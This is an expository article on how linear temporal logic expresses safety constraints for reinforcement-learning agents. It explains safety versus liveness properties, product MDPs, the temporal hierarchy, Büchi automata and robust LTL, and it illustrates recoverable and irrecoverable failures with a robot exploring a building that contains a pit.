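# Safety constraints in linear temporal logic and the recoverability of violations in reinforcement learning

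## Learning agents, traces and the operators of temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time. Its formulas express requirements such as "the machine never enters the danger zone" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, and roboticists and machine-learning researchers have since used it to specify what a robot or a learning agent should do. LTL gives a safety constraint an exact meaning over a system's whole lifetime. It therefore distinguishes constraints that a single mistake makes permanently impossible to satisfy from those that can still be satisfied if the environment allows the agent to recover, a difference the everyday word "safe" can obscure. This difference matters because an agent that learns by trial and error in an unfamiliar environment will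 probably make a mistake sooner or later.

### An agent in an unknown environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and observes the state that follows, usually along with a numerical reward. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In an unknown environment the agent does not know the transition function and has to estimate it from the results of its actions.

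A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each of the agent's possible actions, given the history so far. With ordinary discounted rewards, a good policy needs only the current state, but LTL requirements generally require more of the history, as Yang, Littman and Carbin note in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021). For example, a robot that must inspect a corridor once and then stay at home for good has to behave differently at home before and after the inspection.

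A robot starts in the home room of a building for which it has no map. Nothing bad can happen in the home room, but an unlit passage leads out of it and back again, and somewhere along the passage there is a pit. The robot does not know in advance how likely it is to fall in, or whether the pit has a ramp back to the home room. If there is no ramp, a robot that falls in stays at the bottom forever. A set of states that an agent cannot leave once it is inside is called a trap, and a pit without a ramp is about the simplest example. The robot could avoid the pit by never leaving the home room, but then it would never map the building.

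Research on safe exploration studies robots similar to this one. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a rover must explore an unknown map without taking unsafe actions or getting stuck. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a ground robot crosses a grid where every unsafe state represents an irrecoverable event, such as tipping over or setting off a landmine. The pit, by contrast, is unsafe with or without a ramp, but a fall into it is irrecoverable only if there is no ramp.

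An agent must explore to learn, which means trying actions whose effects it does not yet know. Many exploration methods favour states that the agent has rarely visited. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), such methods assume ergodicity, which means that from any state some policy eventually leads to any other. Most physical systems would break before the exploration had got very far. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) criticises the assumption more sharply, arguing that an ergodic environment poses no real danger because the agent can recover from every mistake. The robot's building meets the assumption if the pit has a ramp and fails it otherwise, but the robot cannot tell from the mouth of the passage whether there is a ramp.

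### Episodes, resets and a single life

Much of reinforcement learning reduces this problem by using resets. In an episodic task, the environment returns to an initial state after each trial, like the board at the start of a new chess game. A continuing task has no resets, so the agent learns over what *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) calls "a single, uninterrupted lifetime". A reset takes almost no effort in simulation, but with a physical robot, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out, it requires either a hard-coded routine or a person to put the robot back.

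*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) measures how much learning algorithms depend on resets. The researchers ran four standard algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets, for 3 million steps a run, then repeated the runs with random resets at probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per step. On a task in which a humanoid must stand up from the floor, the best of these reset rates improved the final reward rate of SAC, one of the four algorithms, by 201%. On a task of pushing an object to a target, resets changed the results by about 2% at most. The largest gain, 1,384% for SAC on a swimming robot, is weaker evidence than it looks because one of the robot's joint angles could grow without limit, so the agent kept meeting unfamiliar values. Most of the algorithms improved greatly once the researchers wrapped the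 angles into a fixed range.

Under another of the algorithms, the humanoid spent long stretches in one small, poor region of the state space, although the environment had a way out. Resets moved it out of places that it could have left by itself but did not. Wan and his co-authors deliberately chose environments where escape was possible, and widened the range of a four-legged robot's leg joints so that it could right itself after flipping over. They left a one-legged hopper out of these tests because it cannot get up once it has fallen, and no algorithm can guarantee a good policy for an agent that may enter a bad state with no exit.

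Few studies so far train agents without any resets. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) removes resets after a fixed time but keeps those after a fall, because learning to stand up again may be impossible with the tasks' existing rewards. A survey, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), finds a similar compromise in EARL, a test suite for learning with few interventions, where agents act alone for long stretches but are still reset from outside.

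### From a run to a trace

An LTL formula does not mention states directly. It is built from atomic propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false at each moment, and a labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state. In the building two propositions are enough. The home room has the labels "safe" and "home", the passage has only "safe", and the pit has neither. As the robot moves, its run (the sequence of states and actions) produces a sequence of label sets, and this sequence is the trace. A robot that leaves home, walks into the passage, falls, climbs out and then stays at home produces

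{safe, home} {safe} { } {safe, home} …

where the dots mean that the last set repeats forever. Traces are always infinite. Two runs through quite different rooms can have the same trace, and then no formula over these labels can tell them apart.

*PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on training agents to follow many different formulas, assumes that the agent has access to the labelling function. This assumption is weaker than it may sound, because the robot may know that a pit is unsafe without knowing which step will drop it into one or whether it could get out.

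### The operators and what they mean

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with operators that refer to time. Write w[0], w[1], w[2] and so on for the label sets of a trace w, and w[j:] for the part of the trace from step j onwards. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Two temporal operators suffice to define the rest:

- Next: w ⊨ X φ when w[1:] ⊨ φ, so φ holds one step later.
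- Until: w ⊨ φ U ψ when there is some j ≥ 0 with w[j:] ⊨ ψ, and w[k:] ⊨ φ for every k from 0 up to but not including j.

A bare proposition such as "safe" concerns only the first step, so w ⊨ safe when "safe" belongs to w[0]. The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", F φ, is short for true U φ. "Always", G φ, is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ is never false. "Weak until", φ W ψ, is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

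| Formula | Exact condition | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| X safe | "safe" at step 1 | { } {safe} { } … | {safe} { } {safe} … |
| F home | "home" at some step | {safe} { } {safe, home} { } … | {safe} { } {safe} … |
| G safe | "safe" at every step | {safe, home} {safe} … | {safe, home} { } {safe} … |
| safe U home | "home" at some step, and "safe" at every step before it | {safe} {safe} {safe, home} { } … | {safe} … |
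| safe W home | as for U, or else "safe" at every step | {safe} … | {safe} { } {safe, home} … |

Weak until (W), unlike until (U), does not require its second condition, ψ, ever to hold (Katoen, 2019, *Model Checking Lecture #7*). Suppose the robot must stay out of the passage until somebody lights it. If nobody ever does and the robot waits at home forever, it satisfies the constraint under W but violates it under U, even though it did nothing wrong.

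People who know some LTL often misuse its operators. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys of students on a university logic course over two years, and of 29 researchers who had met LTL before. When paraphrasing formulas in English, half of the students in the 2021 round and nine of the eleven in 2022 confused U with W. Writing formulas was harder than reading them. The students got 47% of their answers wrong in each of those rounds, and the researchers got 28% wrong. The most common mistake was leaving out G, which is serious in a safety constraint because "safe" without G applies only to the first step.

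Operators also nest, and the order matters. FG safe, "eventually always safe", holds when the agent is safe at every step from some step j on. This form is called persistence. GF safe, "always eventually safe", holds when for every step j there is a safe step at j or later, so the agent is safe infinitely often. This form is called recurrence. Yang and his co-authors match three classic control problems to formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, and driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal. Swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is FG up, since the pendulum starts out hanging down and no policy could satisfy G up. Persistence places no condition on what comes before step j, so a trace that goes safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe, then safe forever satisfies FG safe. A few of the students in Greenman's surveys missed this and thought that the first good step had to begin the permanent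 good stretch.

### Satisfaction probability

A single trace either satisfies a formula or violates it, with no partial credit. A policy, on the other hand, can produce many different traces, since the environment is random and the policy may be too. The satisfaction probability of a policy π for a formula φ, written P(π ⊨ φ), is the probability that a run under π from the initial state has a trace that satisfies φ. Some researchers look for the policy that makes this number as large as possible. Others set a threshold,

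P(π ⊨ φ) ≥ 1 − ε,

and accept any policy that meets it, where ε is the tolerated probability of a violation. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the threshold in this way: the agent seeks the highest expected reward among the policies that keep the probability of violation within the limit.

With ε = 0.05 and the formula G safe, at most one trace in twenty may, on average, contain a fall. But ε does not limit how many falls such a trace contains or how long the robot lies in the pit. Even ε = 0 does not exclude every bad trace. Suppose the formula is GF safe, the pit has a ramp, and each attempt to climb it succeeds with probability one half. The robot could slip back every time, forever, but that trace has probability zero, so it does not lower the probability of satisfying the formula.

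Resets also affect which trace counts. Yang, Littman and Carbin let the agent return to the initial state at any time during learning, and they judge only the final policy. The robot could fall into the pit a thousand times in training and still end up with a policy that satisfies G safe with probability 1. Without resets, the agent produces a single trace that includes every exploratory step. Kazemi and his co-authors regard episodic training as a poor match for formulas about infinite behaviour, partly because such formulas describe the agent's whole life, while training divides it into episodes.

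### One failure, three outcomes

For LTL constraints, a failure is a single time step at which the label "safe" is false. A violation occurs when the whole trace does not satisfy the formula. The everyday statement that a robot "violated safety" by falling into a pit does not distinguish between them. Whether a failure causes a violation depends on the formula and on what happens afterwards.

| What the robot does | G safe | FG safe | GF safe |
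|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Falls, climbs out, never falls again | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Falls and climbs out, over and over, forever | violated | violated | satisfied |
| Falls and never gets out | violated | violated | violated |

After the robot's first fall into the pit, the trace is already a bad prefix for G safe, meaning that no continuation can satisfy the formula. FG safe can still be satisfied, but there has to be a last fall, so the robot must get out and eventually abandon any route on which it would keep falling. GF safe is more lenient, since it requires the robot to get out each time it falls in but allows infinitely many falls.

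After a fall, the ramp makes no difference to G safe, because the violation has already happened. For FG safe and GF safe, the ramp determines whether the robot can still satisfy the constraint. A failure is recoverable when the formula can still come out true and the environment provides a way to make it true. In an unmapped building, the robot knows the formula but has to guess about the ramp.

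## Constraints that one failure breaks for good

G safe is the simplest constraint that a single fall violates permanently. It belongs to a large family that computer scientists call safety properties. A constraint is a safety property if every violation of it happens at some identifiable step, so the term has little to do with danger.

### Safety and liveness

The terms come from work on proving programs correct. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties to be proved about concurrent processes into two kinds. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that something must happen. In his main example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The safety property is that neither process ever adds a message to a full buffer or takes one from an empty buffer. Earlier proofs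 about single programs had covered partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and termination (it does stop). Lamport later recalled that few multiprocess programs ever stop, so he had to generalise both ideas.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They reasoned that if a property forbids some bad thing, the bad thing must be irremediable, because nothing that happens later can undo the fact that it happened. Once the bad thing has happened, the trace so far is a bad prefix: a finite sequence u with uv ⊭ φ for every infinite continuation v. A formula φ is a safety property if every violating trace starts with one:

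w ⊭ φ ⇒ there is some i such that w[0]…w[i]v ⊭ φ for every infinite trace v.

A bad prefix violates the constraint permanently by definition, because every extension of it is also a bad prefix (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010, *Model Checking of Safety Properties*).

A liveness property has no bad prefixes, meaning that for every finite u there is some infinite v with uv ⊨ φ. Alpern and Schneider argue that no looser definition would make sense, because a prefix that ruled the property out would itself be a bad thing, and the property would be partly a safety property. The "good thing" that liveness requires need not be a single event. One of their examples, starvation freedom, requires a process to make progress infinitely often.

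The counterpart of a bad prefix is a good prefix, after which every continuation satisfies the formula. For example, once the robot has been home, nothing can make F home false. Kupferman and Vardi call a property co-safety if every trace that satisfies it starts with a good prefix.

By these definitions, GF safe and FG safe are liveness properties, not safety properties, even though they are about safety. However often the robot has fallen, a continuation in which it is safe forever would still satisfy both formulas. Conversely, G ¬home ("never go home") is a safety property even if going home is harmless.

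Dargasz's (2025) thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a delivery robot that crosses a narrow bridge. The robot must not push anyone into the water, and it must rescue people who have fallen in. Most people would call both of these safety requirements, but only the first is a safety property in the technical sense. "Everyone who falls in is eventually rescued" is a liveness property, because a rescue could always still come. That is too weak for a drowning person, and adding a fixed deadline would turn the rescue requirement into a safety property.

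### Every constraint has a safety part and a liveness part

Many constraints are neither pure safety nor pure liveness, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the two properties can also be defined directly using prefixes. Let P be the set of traces that satisfy the constraint, and let C be the set of all traces with no bad prefix for P. C is the smallest safety property that contains P, and is usually called the safety closure of P. Let L be the liveness property that contains every trace in P and every trace outside C. The traces in both C and L are exactly those in P.

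Finally, L is a liveness property because every finite beginning u has a continuation in L. If u is not a bad prefix for P, some continuation is in P, and hence in L. If u is a bad prefix, every continuation is outside C, and hence in L.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, have since re-proved the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle, so a computer has checked each step. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) proves a version for properties that give each trace a number, such as a response time. In this version, a property's value on a trace is the smaller of the values of its safety part and its liveness part.

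Suppose the far end of the robot's passage has the label "goal", and the constraint is safe U goal: stay safe until reaching the goal, and do reach it. A bad prefix contains a step that is neither "safe" nor "goal", with no "goal" before it. The traces without such a prefix are the ones that satisfy safe W goal, so

safe U goal = (safe W goal) ∧ F goal.

The weak until is the safety part, and "eventually reach the goal" is the liveness part. A robot that falls on its way breaks the safety part at a definite step. A robot that waits at home forever violates only the liveness part, and there is no step at which an observer could say that it has failed. (F goal is a little stricter than the L in the proof, which also contains every trace that has already broken safe W goal. A constraint can have more than one decomposition.)

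The same example shows why safety properties are closed sets in topology. Robots that wait 10, 100 or 1,000 steps before reaching the goal all satisfy safe U goal. The longer a robot waits, the longer its trace matches that of a robot that waits forever, yet this limiting trace violates the formula. This cannot happen with a safety property, because a violating trace differs from every satisfying one within some fixed number of steps.

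Alpern and Schneider's other theorem is more awkward for anyone who writes constraints as a list. As long as a system has at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties. For G safe, one such pair is

(G safe ∨ FG home) and (G safe ∨ FG ¬home).

After a fall, the robot can still satisfy the formula on the left by eventually staying home forever, or the one on the right by eventually staying away forever, but it cannot do both. So even if each of two constraints can still be satisfied after a failure, their conjunction may not be, and checking them one at a time is not enough.

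### Constraints that depend on history

G safe is an invariant, a condition that every state must meet. The current labels are enough to tell whether the robot has just broken it. Other safety properties depend on what happened earlier. *Temporal Properties*, part of Learn TLA+, a tutorial on a specification language, gives an example in which at least one of two servers must never go offline. One server drops out and comes back, and then the other drops out. At least one server is online at every moment, so no state is bad in itself, but the requirement is broken because neither server stays online throughout.

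For the robot, suppose the building also has a laboratory, and a storeroom with a hazardous chemical. The robot must never enter the lab after touching the chemical:

G(chemical → G ¬lab).

Whether the robot may enter the lab depends on its history. Kupferman and Vardi recall an older result that every LTL safety formula is equivalent to one of the form G α, where α refers only to the present and the past. Here α would be "if the robot is in the lab, it has never touched the chemical". A safety property is therefore an invariant of the history so far, rather than of the current state alone.

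An agent cannot store an ever-growing history, and it does not have to. A deterministic finite automaton can keep the part that matters. It has a finite set of memory states, one of which is the initial state q₀, and a transition function Δ that gives the next memory state from the current one and the next label set. It also has a set of accepting states, and it accepts a finite sequence if reading that sequence takes it to one of them. An automaton for a safety property accepts the bad prefixes, so "accepting" here means that the constraint is broken. The lab rule needs three memory states:

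| Memory state | { } | {chemical} | {lab} | {chemical, lab} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (initial) | clean | contaminated | clean | violated |
| Contaminated | contaminated | contaminated | violated | violated |
| Violated (accepting) | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The last row follows from the definition of a bad prefix, which is a sequence with no continuation that satisfies the formula. If u is a bad prefix, then so is ua for any label set a, because every continuation of ua is also a continuation of u. The automaton therefore stays in its violated state once it has entered it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use this argument in *RECREG* for a method that trains agents under what they call regular safety properties, which are safety properties whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise. Every LTL safety formula defines a regular safety property.

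The automata are often small. G safe needs two states. Goodall and Belardinelli also test a rule for the submarine game Seaquest (surface only with a rescued diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never get hit), which needs five. In the worst case, however, Kupferman and Vardi show that the size of an automaton for all the bad prefixes can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Sistla gives a quick sufficient test: a formula is a safety property if negations apply only to atomic propositions and the only temporal operators are G and X.

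Kupferman and Vardi also study smaller automata that accept at least one bad prefix of every violating trace but may miss others, so they can detect a violation late. For example, G(safe ∨ (X home ∧ X ¬home)) is equivalent to G safe, since home can't be both true and false at the same step. A fall therefore already completes a bad prefix, but an automaton built directly from the formula will detect the contradiction only one step later. This delay hardly matters when checking a finished design, but a robot that acts on the automaton's output would react one step late.

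### The product MDP

The building does not keep track of whether the robot has touched the chemical, so the environment's own state is not enough to choose a safe action. The product MDP adds the missing memory. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a memory state, and it starts in (s₀, Δ(q₀, L(s₀))), where L is the labelling function. When the robot takes action a, the environment moves as before and the automaton reads the new labels:

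P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

With this construction, a question about infinite traces becomes a question about reaching a set of states. For any policy π,

P(π ⊨ φ) = 1 − P(π ever reaches a violating state of the product).

The automaton is deterministic, so each run in the building corresponds to exactly one run in the product, and the two runs have the same probability. A run violates a safety property exactly when its trace has a bad prefix, which is exactly when the automaton reaches its violated state.

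Suppose the way from the storeroom to the home room leads past the lab door, and the robot has a 10% chance of entering by accident each time it passes. If it touches the chemical and then passes the door twice, the probability of violation is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If it makes both passes before touching the chemical, the probability is zero. The lab is one state in the original MDP, but in the product, (lab, clean) is harmless and (lab, violated) means the constraint is permanently broken. A policy that depends only on the current product state can let the robot use the lab freely while it is clean and keep it well away from the door afterwards.

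If the transition probabilities are known, one can also compute the lowest probability of violation that any policy can achieve. Call it v(s, q). It equals 1 if q is violating, and otherwise

v(s, q) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′, Δ(q, L(s′))), summed over s′.

The smallest non-negative solution of these equations is v. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need only an upper bound on v. Any function with values between 0 and 1 is such a bound if it equals 1 at the violating states and is nowhere smaller than the right-hand side computed from it. Since their agent does not know the true probabilities, they compute the right-hand side for the worst case among the probabilities that fit the data.

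In an unknown environment, only part of the product is unknown, because the agent has the formula and can build the automaton before it acts. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee for their model-based method therefore depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each environment state, and it does not require separate visits for every memory state. The agent can also learn about several memory states from a single step. For example, a clean robot that enters the lab also learns what would have happened if it had been contaminated. Without this reuse of experience, their model-free agent learned more slowly and reached a low safety probability in a grid world with a 22-state automaton.

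### Hard cases

Weak until is a safety property, but not every failure violates it. Under safe W goal, a robot that reaches the goal without falling has completed a good prefix, so later falls don't violate the constraint. Until then, whether the constraint will be satisfied is undecided. Amjad and colleagues make the same point about ordinary until, where a prefix in which only the first condition has held is neither good nor bad, and the next step could make it either one.

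One failure can permanently violate a constraint even if the constraint is not a safety property. For example, G safe ∧ GF home combines an invariant with a liveness requirement, so the robot must never fall and must keep coming home. One fall violates this for good, so the constraint has bad prefixes. It is still not a safety property, because a robot that stays in the passage forever violates it without ever producing a bad prefix. Amjad and colleagues call a property "bad monitorable" if it has at least one bad prefix or if every trace satisfies it, and this class is strictly larger than the class of safety properties. For a constraint like G safe ∧ GF home, the probability of reaching a violating state is only a lower bound on the probability of violation. For the robot in the passage, the bound is 0 and the true probability is 1, so a learner that only avoided the violating state would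 have no reason to go home.

The hardest case for an agent in an unfamiliar building is a state labelled "safe" from which violation is unavoidable. Suppose the floor slopes down to the pit and is so smooth that any robot on the slope slides in. The slope is labelled "safe" because the robot is unharmed there. The robot has not yet produced a bad prefix for G safe, since every conceivable continuation of a bad prefix must violate the formula, including continuations that this building cannot produce. But v is already 1 on the slope in the product. Goodall and Belardinelli give the examples of a car too close to an obstacle to stop and a submarine that fails to resurface before its oxygen runs out.

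They therefore judge a state by its probability of leading to a violation, not by whether its own label looks harmless. They also assume that any unacceptable risk shows up within some fixed number of steps, so the agent can detect it by looking that far ahead. A shield, which replaces dangerous actions, would have to intervene before the agent reaches the slope, because the edge of the pit is too late. But the formula doesn't specify where the slope begins. The same trace would be harmless in a building with a rougher floor, so the agent has to learn the difference from the transitions, and it may get its first evidence by sliding into the pit.

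## Constraints that can survive failures

A robot sliding down the smooth slope into the pit can no longer satisfy G safe. It may still be able to satisfy FG safe or GF safe, or the even weaker F safe, which requires only one safe step in the trace.

### From always safe to never safe

Each of these constraints follows from the stricter one before it. A robot that is always safe is safe from step 0 on, so it satisfies FG safe. If it is safe from some step j on, every step has a safe step at or after it, so it satisfies GF safe. GF safe means that infinitely many steps are safe, so at least one is, which satisfies F safe. None of these implications holds in reverse. In the table below, S stands for a safe step, U for a failure, 1 for "satisfied" and 0 for "violated".

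| Trace | G safe | FG safe | GF safe | F safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S S S S … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U S S S … | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U S U S … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S U U U … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U U U U … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trace in the middle three rows satisfies one of two neighbouring constraints but not the other. For example, U S U S … satisfies GF safe but not FG safe. F safe is useless for the robot in the building because the robot starts in the home room and so satisfies F safe at step 0, even if it then jumps into the pit and stays there.

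The constraint "every failure is eventually followed by safety" is written G(¬safe → F safe), where the arrow means "implies". It is equivalent to GF safe, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both, even though it requires something only after a failure. At a safe step, F safe is already true because "eventually" includes the present, and at a failure the formula requires it. F safe therefore has to hold at every step, which is what GF safe means. If the constraint also means that the safety then lasts, the formula is G(¬safe → FG safe), which is equivalent to FG safe for much the same reason.

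This works only because failure is exactly the negation of safety. The constraint that every fall is eventually followed by a return home, G(¬safe → F home), is weaker than GF home, because a robot that settles in the passage and never falls satisfies it but violates GF home.

### The temporal hierarchy

Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, classify such constraints by how many of a trace's finite beginnings (its first step, its first two steps, and so on) must belong to a chosen set of good beginnings. Safety constraints require all beginnings to be good, guarantee (or co-safety) constraints require at least one, recurrence constraints require infinitely many, and persistence constraints require all but finitely many. If a beginning is good when it ends in a safe step, these requirements are G safe, F safe, GF safe and FG safe, respectively.

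Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives a larger class called obligation. Combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives reactivity, which contains every LTL formula. Yang and colleagues also list a smallest class, finitary, in which a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a formula holds. They prove that only finitary formulas are learnable with guarantees in an unrestricted environment.

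| Class | Example | Can a finite beginning prove the example satisfied? | Can a finite beginning prove it violated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | safe ∧ X safe | yes | yes |
| Safety | G safe | no | yes |
| Guarantee | F goal | yes | no |
| Obligation | G safe ∨ F goal | yes | no |
| Recurrence | GF safe | no | no |
| Persistence | FG safe | no | no |
| Reactivity | GF home ∧ FG safe | no | no |

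The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties, and the obligation formulas are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties. Negation turns a recurrence property into a persistence property and vice versa. For example, a robot violates GF safe exactly when its trace satisfies FG ¬safe, meaning that from some step on it is never safe.

A constraint higher in the hierarchy is not necessarily better able to survive failures, although the table may suggest this. Recurrence contains every safety property, including G safe, because if we count a beginning as good only when it contains no failure, a trace has infinitely many good beginnings exactly when it never has a failure. Recurrence also contains G safe ∧ GF home, which a single fall violates permanently. G safe ∨ F goal is lower in the hierarchy, but it can survive any number of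 falls if the robot can still reach the goal. Manna and Pnueli describe their classification and the division into safety and liveness as "in some sense" orthogonal. Absolute liveness captures a separate property, whether a constraint can absorb any past.

Persistence is rare among standard specifications, though it seems a natural fit for a learner that makes mistakes and then stops making them. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a documentation page for the temporal-logic software library Spot, assigns each of 55 common patterns from a 1998 collection to the smallest class that contains it. Of these, 37 are safety patterns, 12 recurrence, 2 obligation, 2 reactivity, 1 guarantee and 1 persistence.

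### Automata for infinite traces

The finite automata for safety properties can't detect a violation of GF safe, because GF safe has no bad prefixes. A Büchi automaton reads the whole infinite trace. It has the same parts as a finite automaton but a different acceptance condition. A run is accepting if it visits some accepting state infinitely often, and the automaton accepts a trace if at least one run on that trace is accepting.

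An automaton with two memory states, "up" and "down", is enough for GF safe. It moves to "up" after every safe step and to "down" after every failure, and only "up" is accepting. It visits "up" once for each safe step, so it accepts exactly the traces with infinitely many safe steps. A single safe step leads out of "down", whereas the automaton for G safe can never leave its violated state. The formula therefore always allows recovery, but whether the robot can take a safe step after a failure depends on the building.

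The conjunction of recurrence properties is also a recurrence property, so the robot can have several such duties at once. For GF home ∧ GF goal, an automaton can wait for "home", then for "goal", and then repeat, visiting an accepting state each time it completes a round. It accepts exactly the traces on which it completes infinitely many rounds.

The automaton for GF safe is deterministic, meaning that from each state, each label set leads to exactly one next state. According to Spot, deterministic Büchi automata recognise exactly the recurrence properties, so none recognises FG safe. To show this by contradiction, suppose that one did. After enough safe steps, it must visit an accepting state, because it accepts the trace that is safe forever. After one failure and enough further safe steps, it must visit an accepting state again, because finitely many failures don't violate FG safe. Repeating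 this forever produces a trace with infinitely many failures on which the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton would therefore accept this trace, which violates FG safe.

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which may have several possible next states, can recognise FG safe. It starts in a "waiting" state, where it can read any input, and at any step it may move to an accepting "committed" state, where a failure ends the run. An accepting run exists exactly when there is a last failure or no failure. But a robot that is still running can't determine whether its latest failure was the last, so it has no reliable way to choose when to commit.

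The product MDP in the previous section relied on having exactly one memory state at a time. For FG safe, we can keep this property by reusing the "up" and "down" automaton as a co-Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if the run visits "down" only finitely often. The robot then needs the same two memory states for FG safe as for GF safe. In both cases, the probability of satisfying the constraint depends on which product states the robot keeps visiting forever, and no longer just on whether it ever reaches a violating one.

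### Five truth values for "always"

Ordinary LTL gives the same verdict on G safe, "false", to a robot that falls once and to one that spends its whole life in the pit. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, designed a logic that distinguishes them. Its formulas look like LTL formulas with dots on the temporal operators. The value of "always safe" in robust LTL is simply a row of the first table above, read from left to right:

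1111 > 0111 > 0011 > 0001 > 0000.

Four binary digits allow sixteen combinations, but each constraint in the table implies the next, so a 0 can never follow a 1. The five possible values are therefore 1111, 0111, 0011, 0001 and 0000. Only 1111 means "true", and the other four are increasingly serious ways of being false. The first digit is the ordinary LTL verdict, so a designer who switches to robust LTL loses no information.

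To explain why there should be five values rather than four or twelve, Tabuada and Neider first consider formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G, and whose truth depends on how many steps are safe or unsafe but not on their order. Repeating a step doesn't change the value of such a formula either, because a formula without X ("next") can't distinguish one step from several identical ones in a row. For example, the trace S U S U U S S S … has three failures. Moving the failures to the front gives U U U S S S …, and merging the repeated failures gives U S S S …. Every trace with at least one but only finitely many failures reduces to this form.

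Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021), in *Being Correct Is Not Enough*, present the result by counting safe steps and failures. Each count can be zero, finite but nonzero, or infinite, which makes nine combinations. In an infinite trace at least one count must be infinite, which rules out four combinations and leaves the five rows of the table.

The argument depends heavily on the absence of the next operator, X. With X one can write G(¬safe → XG safe), which allows at most one failure. The order of the steps doesn't affect whether a trace satisfies this formula either, yet the formula distinguishes a trace with one failure from a trace with two. Similar formulas could distinguish two failures from three, and so on, so full LTL can make much finer distinctions than these five.

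Tabuada and Neider's other argument covers the full logic. It uses the four requirements on beginnings as stated in *The Safety-Progress Classification* (Chang, Manna and Pnueli, 1993). Again a beginning is good if it ends in a safe step. The value is 1111 if all beginnings are good, 0111 if all but finitely many are, 0011 if infinitely many are good and infinitely many aren't, 0001 if some are good but only finitely many, and 0000 if none is. This makes the five values as natural as the hierarchy. That seems a fair defence, but it doesn't show that a designer should care about these distinctions more than others. Tabuada and Neider concede that only time can tell whether theirs is the right semantics.

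The scale is coarse. One fall and a thousand falls both give 0111, and Anevlavis and colleagues acknowledge that robust LTL distinguishes only zero, finitely many and infinitely many violations. The scale is even coarser for a constraint that already tolerates violations, such as GF safe. Its robust version takes only three values (1111, 0001 and 0000), because weakening GF safe to FGF safe or GFF safe gives an equivalent formula.

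Checking a system against robust LTL also takes more computation. If n is the number of distinct subformulas, the bound on the size of the automaton grows as 2ⁿ for LTL and as 5ⁿ for robust LTL. Anevlavis and his co-authors reduce 5ⁿ to 3ⁿ for a large part of robust LTL. With ten subformulas, 2ⁿ is about a thousand, 3ⁿ is about 59,000 and 5ⁿ is about ten million.

### Tying the robot's failures to the environment's

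Tabuada and Neider developed robust LTL mainly because of a problem with assumptions. A designer usually promises that a system will behave well only if its environment does. Suppose the passage now has a lamp, and the specification is that if the passage is always lit, the robot is always safe:

G lit → G safe.

In ordinary LTL, an implication is true whenever its left side is false. If the left side requires that the lamp never flicker, a single flicker satisfies the specification, even if the robot then stays in the pit forever.

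Robust LTL changes the implication. If the left side has the value a and the right side has the value b, then a → b is 1111 when a ≤ b, and otherwise it is b. To make the specification fully true, the robot has to do at least as well as the lamp:

| The lamp | Value of "always lit" | What the robot must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| is always on | 1111 | G safe |
| is off at least once, but only finitely often | 0111 | FG safe |
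| is on infinitely often and off infinitely often | 0011 | GF safe |
| is on at least once, but only finitely often | 0001 | F safe |
| is never on | 0000 | nothing |

If the robot does worse than this, the value still shows how badly it failed. Suppose the lamp is off only once, but the robot keeps falling and climbing out forever. The implication then has the value 0011, which is not "true" but shows that the robot was safe infinitely often.

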